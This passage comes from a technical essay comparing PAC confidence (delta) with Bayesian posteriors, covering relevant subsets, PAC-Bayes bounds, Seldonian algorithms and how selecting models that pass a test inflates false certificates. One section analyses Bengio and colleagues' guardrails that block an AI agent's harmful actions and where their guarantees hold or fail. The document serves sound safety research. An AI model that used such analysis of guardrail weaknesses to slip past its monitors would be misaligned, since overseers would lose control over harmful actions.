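Statisticians have similar constructions for confidence sets. Casella describes one by Debabrata Basu for an unknown quantity between 0 and 1. It uses only a random number to choose which set to report: the whole interval with probability 0.9, some fixed subset with probability 0.05, or the complement of that subset with probability 0.05. The reported set contains the unknown quantity exactly 95% of the time, although the random number carries no information about it.

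### Whether such cases are contrived

Nobody would deploy the learner that reverses its answers, and Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, argues that the more natural-looking examples are rigged too. In one he discusses, by James Berger and Robert Wolpert, two independent observations each equal an unknown number plus or minus 1. If the observations differ, their average is the unknown number. If they agree, the analyst has to guess whether it is 1 above or 1 below them. A rule that uses the average when they differ and always guesses 1 below when they agree is right 75% of the time overall, but 100% of the time when they differ and 50% when they agree.

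Spanos objects that the set of possible observations depends on the unknown number, so the data can reveal it by elimination. He calls such a statistical model non-regular and says it blurs the distinction between random variables and their observed values. He also argues that the 75% rule is not a proper confidence interval, partly because it doesn't follow from any optimality criterion.

The threshold example is non-regular in the same way, since a negative example at 0.4 rules out every t below 0.4. But learning works by eliminating bad models whenever the theory assumes that the class contains a perfect one, as in the finite-class argument. Rejecting the threshold example for being non-regular would therefore mean setting aside much of basic PAC theory. More data does not remove the effect either. With ten times as many examples and a tenth of the epsilon, the violation rate among samples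 with a gap above epsilon is still about 18%.

Cousins gives a case from particle physics that is regular. Physicists measure a quantity that can't be negative, such as the rate of a rare process, using an instrument with normally distributed noise of known standard deviation sigma. The most powerful 95% upper limit is the measured value plus 1.64 sigma. Noise can make the measured value negative, and if it is below −1.64 sigma, the upper limit is also negative and certainly wrong. Whatever the true value, the limit is correct at most 90% of the time among measurements below zero, and at most 93.4% of the time among those below 0.7 sigma.

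In practice, physicists disliked the limits for low measurements. The Particle Data Group's standard review of the field eventually dropped them, though Cousins found modified versions in searches at the Large Hadron Collider in 2011.

One modification replaces negative limits with zero. The limit is then always correct when the true value is zero, so no set of samples has a reduced success rate for every true value, and none meets the formal definition of a relevant subset. Cousins doubts that this fixes the underlying problem and suggests considering only the true values for which the limit is correct exactly 95% of the time.

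The same loophole exists in PAC learning. In the threshold example, the true error could never exceed 1% if t were below 0.01. If such values were allowed, the wide-gap samples would no longer count as a relevant subset under a definition that covers every t, even though the violation rate for t = 0.5 would not change.

### When conditioning changes little

Delta itself limits how far conditioning can raise the violation rate. For any set of samples C,

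P(violation | C) ≤ delta / P(C),

because the violations in C can't outnumber all the violations there are. With delta at 0.01, a feature found in half of all samples can raise the rate to at most 2%, and one found in 90% of samples can raise it to about 1.1%. Only a feature found in 2% of samples or fewer can raise it to 50%. The threshold learner comes as close to this limit as it can, since all its violations fall in the 5.6% of samples with wide gaps. To use the bound, the developer has to choose the feature before seeing the data, because every sample belongs to some very rare set.

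Even a rare feature of the sample may have no consistent effect on the violation rate. Suppose a developer runs the zero-error test on an image classifier, and 10% of the images in D are taken at night. She expects about 46 night images among the 459 but gets only 30. Before the draw, any model with a true error of 1.1% has a 0.62% chance of passing. Given 30 night images, that chance rises to 3.0% for a model whose errors are all on night images and falls to 0.51% for one whose errors are all on day images. The shortage of night images is recognisable, but it raises the violation rate for some models and lowers it for others, so it is not a relevant subset. The developer may still want to test more night images.

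The same distinction arises in physics. *Coverage Is Not Ordering* (2026) examines how confidence intervals perform as the measurements behind them become more discrepant. Selecting only high-discrepancy or only low-discrepancy samples changes how often the intervals are correct, but neither selection meets Buehler's stricter definition throughout the range studied. A set that combines samples of extremely low and very high discrepancy can meet it, at least approximately.

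Some standard methods provably have no harmful relevant subsets. Casella reports a result of Robinson's that if an observation equals an unknown value plus noise with a known distribution, the interval extending a fixed distance on either side of the observation has no semi-relevant subsets. Student's t interval, the usual confidence interval for a mean when the variance is unknown, has semi-relevant subsets on which it is correct less often than stated. But Robinson showed that the shortfall can be arbitrarily small for some values of the mean and variance, so these subsets are not relevant.

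Pawitan and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain regularity conditions, no relevant subsets remain if the confidence level is calculated from the full likelihood, which is the probability of the complete data as a function of the unknown quantity. The threshold learner's 99% is calculated without the gap, which is part of the data, and the PAC proof does not require it.

When relevant subsets do exist, it may be unclear which one to use. A sample with a gap of 0.012 belongs to the set of samples with gaps below 0.02, where the violation rate is 0.94%, and to the set with gaps above 0.01, where the rate is 18%. Among samples with a gap of exactly 0.012, the rate is 17%. Here the exact gap is the natural choice because it includes the information in the other two. In other problems, the subsets can't be ranked by how much information they include. Cousins notes that overlapping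 subsets can even shift the rate in opposite directions, and that statisticians have no general method for building intervals that perform as stated on every recognisable subset.

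## The Bayesian posterior and how it differs from delta

Conditioning on the whole sample gives a violation probability of 0 or 1 as long as D stays fixed. Bayesian statistics gets an answer in between by treating D as uncertain too, with a prior over the possible distributions. For the test of a finished model, the two kinds of statement are:

P(a certificate is issued and the true error exceeds epsilon, given D) ≤ delta, for every D

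P(the true error exceeds epsilon, given S) = a number that depends on the prior

In the first line D is given and the sample is random, while in the second the sample is given and D is random. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning*, draw the same contrast between a confidence interval and a Bayesian credible interval. Given the observed sample, a 95% credible interval contains the unknown quantity with 95% probability. They add that this probability is subjective because it relies on the prior.

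The posterior cannot be calculated from delta alone, because it also depends on how plausible bad models were before the data were seen and on how bad they were likely to be.

### A clean test under different priors

Beta distributions make convenient priors for the true error p. The density of Beta(a, b) is proportional to p^(a−1)·(1−p)^(b−1), and its mean is a/(a+b). Multiplying the prior density by (1−p)^459, the probability of a clean test, gives a posterior of Beta(a, b+459).

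The uniform prior, which treats every true error from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, is Beta(1, 1). After a clean test the posterior is Beta(1, 460), and the probability that the true error is at most 1% is 1 − 0.99^460, or 99.02%. Someone with this prior can be 99% sure that the certificate is correct, which is what most people take "99% confident" to mean.

Suppose another developer has built many similar models, and their true errors have mostly been around 2%. She uses a Beta(20, 980) prior, which has a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of about 0.44 percentage points. After the same clean test, her posterior is Beta(20, 1439). The probability that the certificate is true, meaning that the true error is at most 1%, has risen from 0.33% to only about 10%. Under her prior, the chance of a clean test was only about 1 in 2,000.

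| Prior for the true error | P(at most 1%) before the test | Chance of a clean test | P(at most 1%) after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99), mean 1% | 63% | 17.7% | 99.6% |
| Uniform, mean 50% | 1% | 0.22% | 99.0% |
| Beta(20, 980), mean 2% | 0.33% | 0.049% | 10% |
| Certain that it is 1.1% | 0% | 0.62% | 0% |

Delta is 0.01 in every row. The uniform prior leads to much more confidence than the Beta(20, 980) prior, even though its mean is 50% rather than 2%. It puts most of its weight on error rates so high that a clean test is practically impossible, and the test eliminates them. The remaining weight is near 1%, and the uniform prior has as much weight between 0 and 1% as between 1% and 2%. The Beta(20, 980) prior has more than 150 times as much weight between 1% and 2%, where models sometimes pass, as it has below 1%.

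Either posterior also gives a probability that the model errs on the next input, which equals the posterior mean of the true error. This probability is 1/461, or 0.22%, for the uniform prior and 1.37% for the Beta(20, 980) prior. Haußmann and colleagues distinguish predictive uncertainty, which is about a future observation, from inference uncertainty, which is about an inferred quantity such as the true error. The 0.22% is a predictive probability, so it should not be compared with delta.

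### Why the two numbers often agree

The uniform prior gives a posterior probability of 99.02%, while one minus the largest possible violation rate of the zero-error test is 99.01%. This near-agreement has an exact explanation that also covers tests with errors.

The standard exact upper confidence limit for an error rate is the Clopper–Pearson limit. After k errors in n tests, it is the true error rate u at which a model would make k or fewer errors with probability delta. It can be written as the following posterior quantile.

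1. Imitate the tests by drawing n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 and counting an error for each number below u. There are k or fewer errors exactly when the (k+1)th smallest number is above u.
2. The (k+1)th smallest of n uniform numbers has a Beta(k+1, n−k) distribution. (The coverage curve in conformal prediction comes from the same fact.)
3. The limit u is therefore the point that a Beta(k+1, n−k) variable exceeds with probability delta.
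4. A Beta(a, b) prior leads to a Beta(a+k, b+n−k) posterior. This is the distribution in step 3 if a = 1 and b = 0.

The Clopper–Pearson upper limit is thus the 1 − delta quantile of the posterior from a Beta(1, 0) prior. That prior is improper because its density, proportional to 1/(1−p), grows so fast near p = 1 that its integral is infinite. Bayes' rule still gives a proper posterior once the model has answered at least one input correctly. Few people would hold Beta(1, 0) as a belief, since it leans heavily towards models that are always wrong. But the uniform prior gives the same posterior as Beta(1, 0) with one extra correct answer, which makes little difference after 459 of them.

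The lower confidence limit corresponds to a Beta(0, 1) prior, which favours perfect models. A two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval therefore doesn't come from any single Beta prior.

The same algebra shows how much evidence an informative prior contains. Compared with Beta(1, 0), the Beta(20, 980) prior adds 19 errors and 980 correct answers. After a clean test of 459 answers, it gives the same posterior as Beta(1, 0) would after 19 errors in 1,458 answers. The developer with this prior would need about 2,200 error-free answers, instead of 459, to reach a posterior probability of 99%.

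Delta and the posterior probability of a violation can also differ when the prior is nearly flat. For the threshold learner with a flat prior on the true threshold, a sample with a gap of 0.05 gives a posterior violation probability of 80%, although delta is 0.01. The two can also differ when a developer decides when to stop testing based on the results so far. Suppose she certifies a model if its first 459 answers are all correct, but if exactly one is wrong, she tests 203 more inputs and certifies if those are all correct. One error in 662 tests would justify a certificate at epsilon = delta = 0.01 if she had planned 662 tests from the start. But because her plan gives the model two chances to pass, a model with a true error just above 1% gets a certificate in 0.99% + 0.60% = 1.59% of repetitions. The posterior doesn't depend on the plan, because the probability of the observed answers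 is p·(1−p)^661 either way. With a uniform prior, one error in 662 tests gives a 99.0% probability that the true error is at most 1%.

### Averaging the posterior over samples

Delta limits the average posterior for every proper prior on the distributions that the guarantee allows, but it doesn't determine the posterior for a particular sample.

Write q(S) for the posterior probability of a violation given the sample S, with q(S) = 0 if the procedure issues no certificate. Imagine drawing D from the prior and then drawing S from D. There are two ways to calculate the overall probability of a violation. Grouping the outcomes by sample gives the average of q(S). Grouping them by distribution gives the average of P(violation, given D), which is at most delta for every D. The two calculations must agree, so

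E[q(S)] = E[P(violation, given D)] ≤ delta,

where the first average is over the samples that the prior predicts and the second is over the prior itself.

In the zero-error test, q(S) can be positive only when the sample is clean, so its average is the probability of a clean sample times the posterior probability, given a clean sample, that the model is bad. For the Beta(20, 980) prior, this is 0.049% × 90%, or 0.044%. For someone certain that the true error is 1.1%, it is 0.62% × 100%, or 0.62%. Both averages are below 1%, even though the posterior probability of a bad model after a clean sample is high in each case.

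Markov's inequality limits how often the posterior probability of a violation, q(S), can be large, given its average. If q(S) were at least 10% on more than a tenth of samples, those samples alone would bring the average above 1%. So with delta at 0.01, q(S) reaches 10% on at most 10% of samples and 50% on at most 2%. The actual share may be smaller. For the threshold learner with a flat prior, q(S) reaches 10% on about 3.6% of samples.

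Before seeing the data, a Bayesian can use this bound on the average posterior probability to judge a procedure. Suppose members of a safety committee have very different priors about a model. They disagree about what a clean test would show, but each expects the posterior probability of a violation to average at most 1%. They could therefore adopt the test without first agreeing on a prior.

Once the sample arrives, the members need the probability for that sample rather than the average. A member with a uniform prior now gives the certificate a 1% chance of being false, and a member with the Beta(20, 980) prior gives it a 90% chance. Both figures are consistent with what the members expected before the test. The second member's prior made this result very improbable, and the sample is one of the rare ones for which q(S) is large.

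A rough idea of the prior is sometimes enough to bound the posterior. The posterior probability of a violation after a clean test is at most delta divided by the prior chance of a clean test, because only a clean sample contributes to the average. Someone who thought the model had at least an even chance of passing can conclude that the certificate is false with probability at most 2%, without specifying the rest of the prior. For the Beta(1, 99) prior, the bound is 5.6%, while the exact posterior probability is 0.4%.

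The averaging argument also requires a prior that covers only distributions in the stated family. If someone assigns probability w to the assumptions being false, for example because test inputs leaked into the training data, the average can be as high as w + (1 − w)·delta. With w at 5% and delta at 1%, that bound is 5.95%, and lowering delta cannot bring it below 5%.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds are a family of PAC guarantees that use the words "prior" and "posterior". Delta is still a probability over samples in these bounds, although the name suggests that they give posterior probabilities of error.

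A small extension of the finite-class argument shows what the prior is for. The earlier derivation gave each of the 2^20 models an equal share of delta. A developer may divide delta unequally, as long as she does so before drawing the sample. If she assigns each model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to 1, then the share for h is delta·P(h). With probability at least 1 − delta, every model that makes no errors on the m examples has a true error of at most

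(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/delta)) / m.

With equal weights, 1,847 examples certify that any such model has an error of at most 1%. If she gives half the weight to one favourite and spreads the rest evenly, the same examples certify the favourite at 0.29% and the others at 1.04%. The guarantee holds whether she chose the favourite for a good reason or at random. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a version of this bound that allows errors on the sample. He notes that the prior need not contain the true hypothesis and that training need not use the prior. A prior very different from the one implicit in training only makes the bound looser.

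The weights work for a finite or countable class, but in a continuous class a single model usually has no weight at all. PAC-Bayes bounds get around this by evaluating a learner that returns a probability distribution Q over models and draws a new model from it for each prediction. In place of ln(1/P(h)) they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖Q₀), the average of ln(Q(h)/Q₀(h)) over models drawn from Q, where Q₀ is the prior. Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*, give David McAllester's classical bound in this form: with probability at least 1 − delta over samples of size m,

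average true error under Q ≤ average sample error under Q + √[ (KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln((m+2)/delta)) / (2m − 1) ].

Suppose the prior is uniform over the 2^20 models, the sample has 100,000 examples and delta is 0.01. If Q puts all its weight on one model with no sample errors, the divergence is ln(2^20), or 13.86, and the bound is 1.22%. If 1,024 models have no sample errors and Q is uniform over them, the divergence falls to 6.93 and the bound to 1.07%. The square root makes this bound weak when the sample error is zero. Rivasplata and colleagues also give a refined version that lowers the 1.22% to about 0.03%.

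Neither distribution has to express a belief. Rivasplata and colleagues explain that the prior is an analytical device the learner may or may not use, and that the posterior can be any distribution the learner computes from the data, including one that doesn't follow from Bayes' rule. In the single-model case above, Q puts all its weight on one model. This only describes which model the learner uses and doesn't imply that anyone is certain it is the right one.

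*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) points out that the theorem even allows the prior to depend on D, which nobody knows, as long as the prior is fixed independently of the sample. An ordinary Bayesian prior could not be chosen this way, because it is supposed to describe what someone thought before learning about D. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) states that "every valid prior yields a valid bound". A bad choice leads to a large divergence, which can make the bound too loose to be useful. In the Beta calculations, by contrast, a bad prior gives a misleading probability, and the user cannot tell from the answer that it is misleading.

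PAC-Bayes bounds have one real connection with Bayes' rule. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) shows that a closely related bound is smallest when Q is the "Gibbs posterior", which multiplies each model's prior weight by e^(−λr), where r is the model's average loss on the sample and λ is a constant set in advance. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each observation, and λ is the number of examples, this multiplication is Bayes' rule. The learner's distribution is then an ordinary posterior, but the delta in the bound on its average error is still not a posterior probability.

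Alquier also shows how easily the two get mixed up in notation. After computing a bound from data, he writes, one gets something like "P over S of (true error ≤ 0.12) ≥ 0.99". If 0.12 is a constant, this means that at least 99% of samples lead to a model with true error at most 0.12. The theorem doesn't imply that, because another sample could have given a bound of 0.2.

### Learning theory with a prior over targets

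PAC-Bayes theory uses the prior as a tool for the proof, while another branch of learning theory treats it as an assumption about the world. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) wrote *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* in response to practitioners who found worst-case sample sizes far too pessimistic. They assume that the correct rule is drawn from a prior over the class. After m labelled examples, the posterior is the prior restricted to the rules that agree with every label, rescaled to sum to 1.

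One learner they study, the Gibbs algorithm, draws a rule from this posterior and uses it to predict the next label. With a uniform prior, this is the learner that picks at random among the rules with no mistakes on the sample. Let V be the prior weight of the rules that agree with the labels so far, and V′ the weight that remains after the next label. The algorithm mispredicts that label with probability 1 − V′/V, which is at most ln(V/V′), the information that the label provides. If there are 2^20 equally probable rules, the information from all the labels adds up to at most ln(2^20), or about 13.86, so the algorithm makes at most that many mistakes on average, however long the sequence.

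The distribution over rules is a true posterior here. The mistake probabilities are, in general, averages over rules drawn from the prior, and there is no delta. As shown above, a PAC guarantee implies an average guarantee for every prior. However, an average guarantee for one prior doesn't imply a PAC guarantee, because an average error of 1% could come from a learner that is always wrong about one rule in a hundred and perfect on the rest. Haussler and colleagues also analyse the case where the rules are drawn from a different prior than the learner's. Their bound on the total number of mistakes then includes a penalty for the distance between the two priors.

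The extra assumption makes the analysis sensitive to structure in the problem. Jeon and Van Roy, who develop a modern theory of the same kind, compare two classification problems with d input features. In one, the correct answer depends on a single feature, and in the other on all d. The first should be easier to learn, but standard worst-case analysis with the same class of models gives both the same bound. An analysis with a prior that favours simple dependence can distinguish them. If the real problem isn't simple, such a prior may make the forecast of the learner's error too optimistic, but the worst-case bound would still hold.

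### Bounding the probability of harm

Some proposals for controlling AI systems combine a posterior with a delta. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail that blocks an AI agent's proposed action if the probability of harm is too high. The guardrail has a list of theories about the world, each of which gives a probability that the action causes harm. Bayes' rule updates the weight of each theory as data arrive.

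The simplest guardrail averages the harm probabilities from all the theories, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. If a theory with 2% of the weight predicts harm with probability 90% and all the others predict none, the average is 1.8%. That is a correct posterior probability given the prior, but if that theory is true, the action has a 90% chance of causing harm. Bengio and colleagues therefore look for an upper bound on the harm probability under the true theory. Their argument for data that need not be independent has three steps.

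1. Suppose the true theory has prior weight w, which must be above zero. As data arrive from the true theory, the inverse of its posterior weight doesn't increase on average. It follows that the probability of its posterior weight ever falling below delta·w is at most delta.
2. Rank the theories by posterior weight, and keep each one that has at least a fraction alpha of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. If alpha is less than delta·w, then with probability at least 1 − delta the true theory is among those kept at every point in time.
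3. Whenever the true theory is among them, the highest harm probability that any of them gives is at least as high as the true one.

The weights used for ranking are posterior probabilities. Delta is a probability over the data that the true theory could generate, and the result holds for each possible true theory separately. The harm probabilities are more like the true error, since each describes how often an event would happen if a given theory were true.

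To choose alpha, the developer needs a lower limit on w, the prior weight of a theory she can't identify. In the paper's experiment, an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options whose rewards depend on an unknown vector, and the episode ends in an explosion if a reward is above a threshold. The 1,024 possible vectors have equal prior weight, so a delta of 0.01 requires alpha to be below about one in 100,000. With alpha close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action. Higher values let the agent earn more reward, but the theorem gives no guarantee when alpha is above 1/1,024.

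At those higher values of alpha, the guardrail's estimate still matched or exceeded the true harm probability much more often than the theorem requires, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, which are the kind a guardrail is meant to catch, the estimate was usually too low when alpha was large.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a guardrail that estimates the probability that an action leads to harm and compares it with a threshold. That probability is a posterior because it comes from a Bayesian model of the world. Comparing it with a threshold doesn't by itself give a delta.

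A later version of the proposal adds a second probability. In Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a neural network learns to approximate the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset, and a guardrail uses its predictions to decide which outputs to release. The paper calls a trained network dangerous if deploying it behind this guardrail would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set amount, compared with releasing nothing. The exact posterior, not the network's own estimate, determines whether the harm counts. The main theorem then limits the probability that training produces a dangerous network:

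P(training produces a dangerous network) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous networks among randomly initialised ones with about the same training loss, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network would be at most 0.1%. This bound resembles delta in that it limits how often a procedure gives a bad result, but here the randomness comes from initialisation and training, with the dataset held fixed.

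Neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, as the paper acknowledges. Finding many dangerous networks would refute a claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The theorem follows in a few lines if C exists, so its practical value depends on the informal arguments that C and R are both small. Because harm is judged using the exact posterior, a network can count as safe while causing a kind of harm that the dataset gave no reason to expect.

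## Deploying only the models that pass

Developers usually test models to decide which ones to deploy, so users only encounter the models that passed. Delta limits how often a bad model passes, but it doesn't limit the share of bad models among those that pass, even if the developer runs every test correctly on fresh data.

Suppose a developer picks a model at random from a pool of candidates and tests it. The probability of a violation is at most delta for every candidate, so it is also at most delta on average over the pool. As with any feature of the sample, dividing by the probability of passing gives a ceiling on the violation rate among the models that pass:

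P(true error > epsilon, given certified) = P(violation) / P(certified) ≤ delta / P(certified),

where P(certified) is the chance that a randomly picked candidate passes. With delta at 0.01, the ceiling rules nothing out if one candidate in a hundred or fewer passes.

### A thousand candidates

Suppose 999 of 1,000 candidates have a true error of 1.1%, and one has a true error of 0.1%. The developer runs the zero-error test on each candidate with fresh inputs. A bad candidate passes with probability 0.62%, and the good one with probability 63%. On average, 6.2 bad models and 0.63 good ones pass, so about 91% of passes are violations.

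The result depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of bad models in the pool before testing:

| Bad candidates out of 1,000 | Bad models that pass | Good models that pass | Bad share of passes | Ceiling from delta / P(certified) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 6.2 | 0.63 | 91% | none (above 100%) |
| 900 | 5.6 | 63 | 8% | 15% |
| 500 | 3.1 | 316 | 1% | 3% |

In every row, a good model is about 101 times as likely to pass as a bad one, so passing the test divides the odds that a model is bad by about 101. Odds of 999 to 1 become about 10 to 1, and even odds become about 1 to 101.

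The factor of 101 depends on how often good models pass, which delta does not determine. Suppose half of the candidates have a true error of 1.1% and the other half have 0.9%, which is just good enough. The better half pass only 1.6% of the time, so about 28% of the models that pass are bad, compared with half of the original pool. In the extreme case, a procedure could ignore the models and certify one in a hundred at random. It would have a valid delta of 0.01, but the share of bad models among those it certified would be the same as in the original pool.

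A stricter test lowers delta, but it also lowers P(certified). Raising the number of inputs per candidate from 459 to 688 lowers delta to 0.001 and, in the pool with 999 bad models, reduces the bad share of passes from 91% to about 50%. The ceiling is still about 100%, because only about one candidate in a thousand passes.

A developer seldom knows the base rate, but she can see how many candidates pass. If she tests 1,000 candidates at a delta of 0.01, she should expect at most 10 false certificates. If about 320 pass, most of the certificates must be true unless she has been very unlucky, but if only seven pass, all seven could easily be false.

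### The same problem in medical testing

Screening for a rare disease involves the same arithmetic. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test detects 63% of cases but is also positive for 0.62% of healthy people. About 91% of the people who test positive are then healthy. Testing positive corresponds to passing, and a healthy person corresponds to a bad model. Delta is like a ceiling on the false-positive rate, the chance that a healthy person tests positive. A patient who tests positive wants to know the chance that they are healthy, which also depends on how common the disease is.

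Doctors often follow a positive screening result with a second test, and a developer can likewise retest the models that pass. If she runs 459 new inputs through each one, an average of 0.04 bad models and 0.40 good ones pass again. The share of bad models among those that pass falls from 91% to about 9%. The second test has the same delta as the first, but a much larger share of the models entering it are good.

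The base rate also depends on where the candidates come from. A team that generates thousands of variants by random search will probably have a larger share of bad models than one that submits a few carefully built models. Its certificates can then deserve much less trust, even if both teams use the same test and the same delta.

### Bounds computed from the sample

Many guarantees give an upper bound on the error that is calculated from the sample, instead of an epsilon chosen in advance. A developer might deploy a model only if this bound is below 5%. Delta is a probability over all samples, including those for which the bound is too high and she deploys nothing.

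Suppose she tests a finished model on 100 fresh inputs and computes the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its error rate. The limit is 2.95% after no errors, 4.66% after one error and 6.16% after two. She therefore deploys the model if it makes at most one error.

If the model's true error is 5.5%, it makes at most one error in about 2.4% of repetitions. The upper limit is correct in the other 97.6%, which is better than the guaranteed 95%. But she deploys the model only when the limit is below 5%, so the limit is wrong every time she deploys it.

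This deployment rule amounts to issuing a certificate with epsilon at 5%. If a deployed model's true error is above 5%, its bound has failed, so P(deployed and true error above 5%) is at most delta. Dividing delta by the probability of deployment gives the same upper limit as before on the probability that a deployed model's true error is above 5%. The same reasoning applies to PAC-Bayes bounds and any other bound used to decide whether to deploy a model.

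The computed bound can also be wrong when the deployed model is acceptable. A model with a true error of 3% makes no errors in 4.8% of repetitions and exactly one in 14.7%, so she deploys it 19.5% of the time. In about a quarter of those deployments, the ones where the model made no errors, she reports a limit of 2.95%, which is below the true error. The claim that the true error is below 5% is correct in every deployment of this model.

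### Seldonian algorithms

Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, made the option of returning nothing part of the guarantee. They introduced Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction, which let a user set a limit on unsafe or unfair behaviour. The user supplies a function g that is positive when a model behaves unacceptably. If a(S) is what the algorithm returns from the data S, the guarantee is

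P over S of (g(a(S)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − delta.

A typical Seldonian algorithm has three steps:

1. Split the data into two parts. Their regression algorithms use 20% of the data for choosing a model and 80% for testing it.
2. Use the first part to choose one candidate that should perform well and is likely to pass the test.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on g for that candidate. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

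The definition of a Seldonian algorithm requires g(No Solution Found) ≤ 0, so returning no model counts as acceptable. Delta therefore limits the probability that the algorithm returns a model and the model is unacceptable. Thomas and colleagues point out that an algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" is trivially Seldonian.

Among the models that the algorithm returns, the share that is unacceptable can exceed delta and be as high as delta divided by the probability of returning a model. If delta is 0.05 and the algorithm returns a model for only 6% of datasets, up to five in six of those models could be unacceptable.

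Counting "No Solution Found" as acceptable makes sense when there is a safe fallback. In one experiment, Thomas and colleagues used a simulator of human metabolism to adjust insulin doses for type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that a new dosing policy must not make low blood sugar more prevalent than it was under the existing policy. When the algorithm found no solution, the simulated patient kept the existing policy, which met the constraint automatically. Delta then bounds the chance that the policy the patient ends up with, new or old, violates the constraint. It doesn't directly bound that chance among patients whose policy changed, although none of the 200 trials produced a policy that violated the constraint. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may not work where some other decision has to be made.

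Descriptions of the guarantee often leave out the fallback. Thomas and colleagues say that if one ran the algorithm on many datasets, at most roughly 100·delta% of the resulting solutions would behave undesirably. That is correct only if "No Solution Found" counts as a solution. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes Seldonian bounds as applying to "the deployed policy", which is correct if that includes the fallback. It later states that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns, which is easier to misread as a claim about returned models alone.

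Experiments can measure both how often an algorithm returns a solution and how often it behaves undesirably. UMass' *Plotting*, a tutorial on these algorithms, runs 1,000 trials at each sample size and plots the two rates separately. With delta at 0.1 for each constraint, the algorithm returned a solution about 80% of the time once it had enough data, and its rate of undesirable behaviour never exceeded 0.005. That rate is a share of all trials, so 0.005 would be about 0.6% of returned solutions if the algorithm returned one 80% of the time, but 10% if it returned one only 5% of the time. With very little data, the rate can be near zero because the algorithm rarely returns a solution.

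The Seldonian Toolkit's *Overview* defines the failure rate as the probability that a solution is unsafe "despite the SA [Seldonian algorithm] returning a solution it determined to be safe." This could mean a share of all trials or a share of the trials that returned a solution. Only the share of all trials should be compared with delta. The software records whether each trial's solution passed the safety test and whether it failed on the ground-truth data, so a user can calculate either share.

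In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) applied the same design to language models. They train a candidate model to be helpful, then use held-out prompts to test whether its average harmfulness, as scored by a separate cost model, is below a threshold. Their proof correctly bounds the probability that the algorithm returns an unsafe model. Near the end of the proof, however, they state that the candidate itself is safe with probability at least 1 − delta, which the theorem doesn't need and which doesn't follow. Training could produce an unsafe candidate every time, and the bound would still hold if the test rejected nearly all of them.

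In the experiment with delta at 0.1, all 30 candidates passed the test and none was unsafe on a large held-out dataset. When every candidate passes, the failure rate among returned models is the same as the overall failure rate. With only 30 trials, the 95% upper limit on that rate would be 9.5%, just below delta, even if the trials were independent.

### Many certificates at once

A developer who runs 100 tests at a delta of 0.01 will get at most one false certificate on average, whether or not the tests are independent, because averages add. This limit depends on the number of tests she runs, not the number of certificates she gets. If she needed 10,000 tests to get 100 certificates, the limit on the average number of false ones is 100.

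If each of 100 tests has a violation probability of 1%, the chance of at least one false certificate depends on how the tests are related. If they are independent, the chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If all the violations occur on the same samples, the chance is 1%, but then all 100 certificates are false. If no two violations occur together, the chance is 100%.

The union-bound correction used for smoothed images also works here. If each test uses a delta of 0.0001, the chance of any false certificate is at most 1%, whether or not the tests are independent. The zero-error test then requires 917 inputs per model instead of 459. Assuming independence would reduce this only to 916.

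The correction also makes more good models fail. A model with a true error of 0.1% passes the longer test 40% of the time, compared with 63% before. With 1,000 candidates, each test needs 1,146 inputs, and the same model passes 32% of the time. In the pool with 999 bad models, using the 1,146-input test reduces the share of passing models that are bad from 91% to about 1%.

Seldonian algorithms use the union bound when a constraint has several parts. For example, to keep a measure of discrimination between −0.05 and 0.05, an algorithm can test each limit at delta/2. Thomas and colleagues also considered letting an algorithm choose any model for which the data give enough confidence in its safety. They rejected this approach because, with |Θ| possible models, the probability of choosing an unsafe one could be as high as delta·|Θ|, capped at 100%. Testing a single candidate on separate data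 avoids this problem but leaves less data for choosing the candidate.

*SNPL* (2025) proposes adding noise when selecting a policy, so that the choice depends only weakly on any one data point. The analyst can then use the same data to choose and evaluate a policy, with a guarantee that accounts for the selection. This avoids both splitting the data and correcting for every candidate.

### The false coverage-statement rate

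A developer with many candidates may accept a few false certificates if they are a small share of all certificates issued. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters*, defined the false coverage-statement rate to measure this share. It is the average share of false intervals among those the analyst selects, counted as zero if she selects none. In the pool with 999 bad models, the rate for the unadjusted zero-error test is about 90%.

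Their adjustment widens the reported intervals. If the analyst selects R of m candidates and wants a rate of at most q, she gives each selected interval a failure level of R·q/m. For independent tests with a fixed passing rule, the argument is short:

1. Take one candidate and fix the results of all the others. If this candidate passes, the total number of passes is some known number r.
2. The probability that it passes and its interval is false is at most r·q/m, because that is the interval's failure level.
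3. A false interval among r selected ones adds 1/r to the false share. The candidate therefore adds at most (1/r)·(r·q/m) = q/m on average.
4. Adding this up over all m candidates gives at most q.

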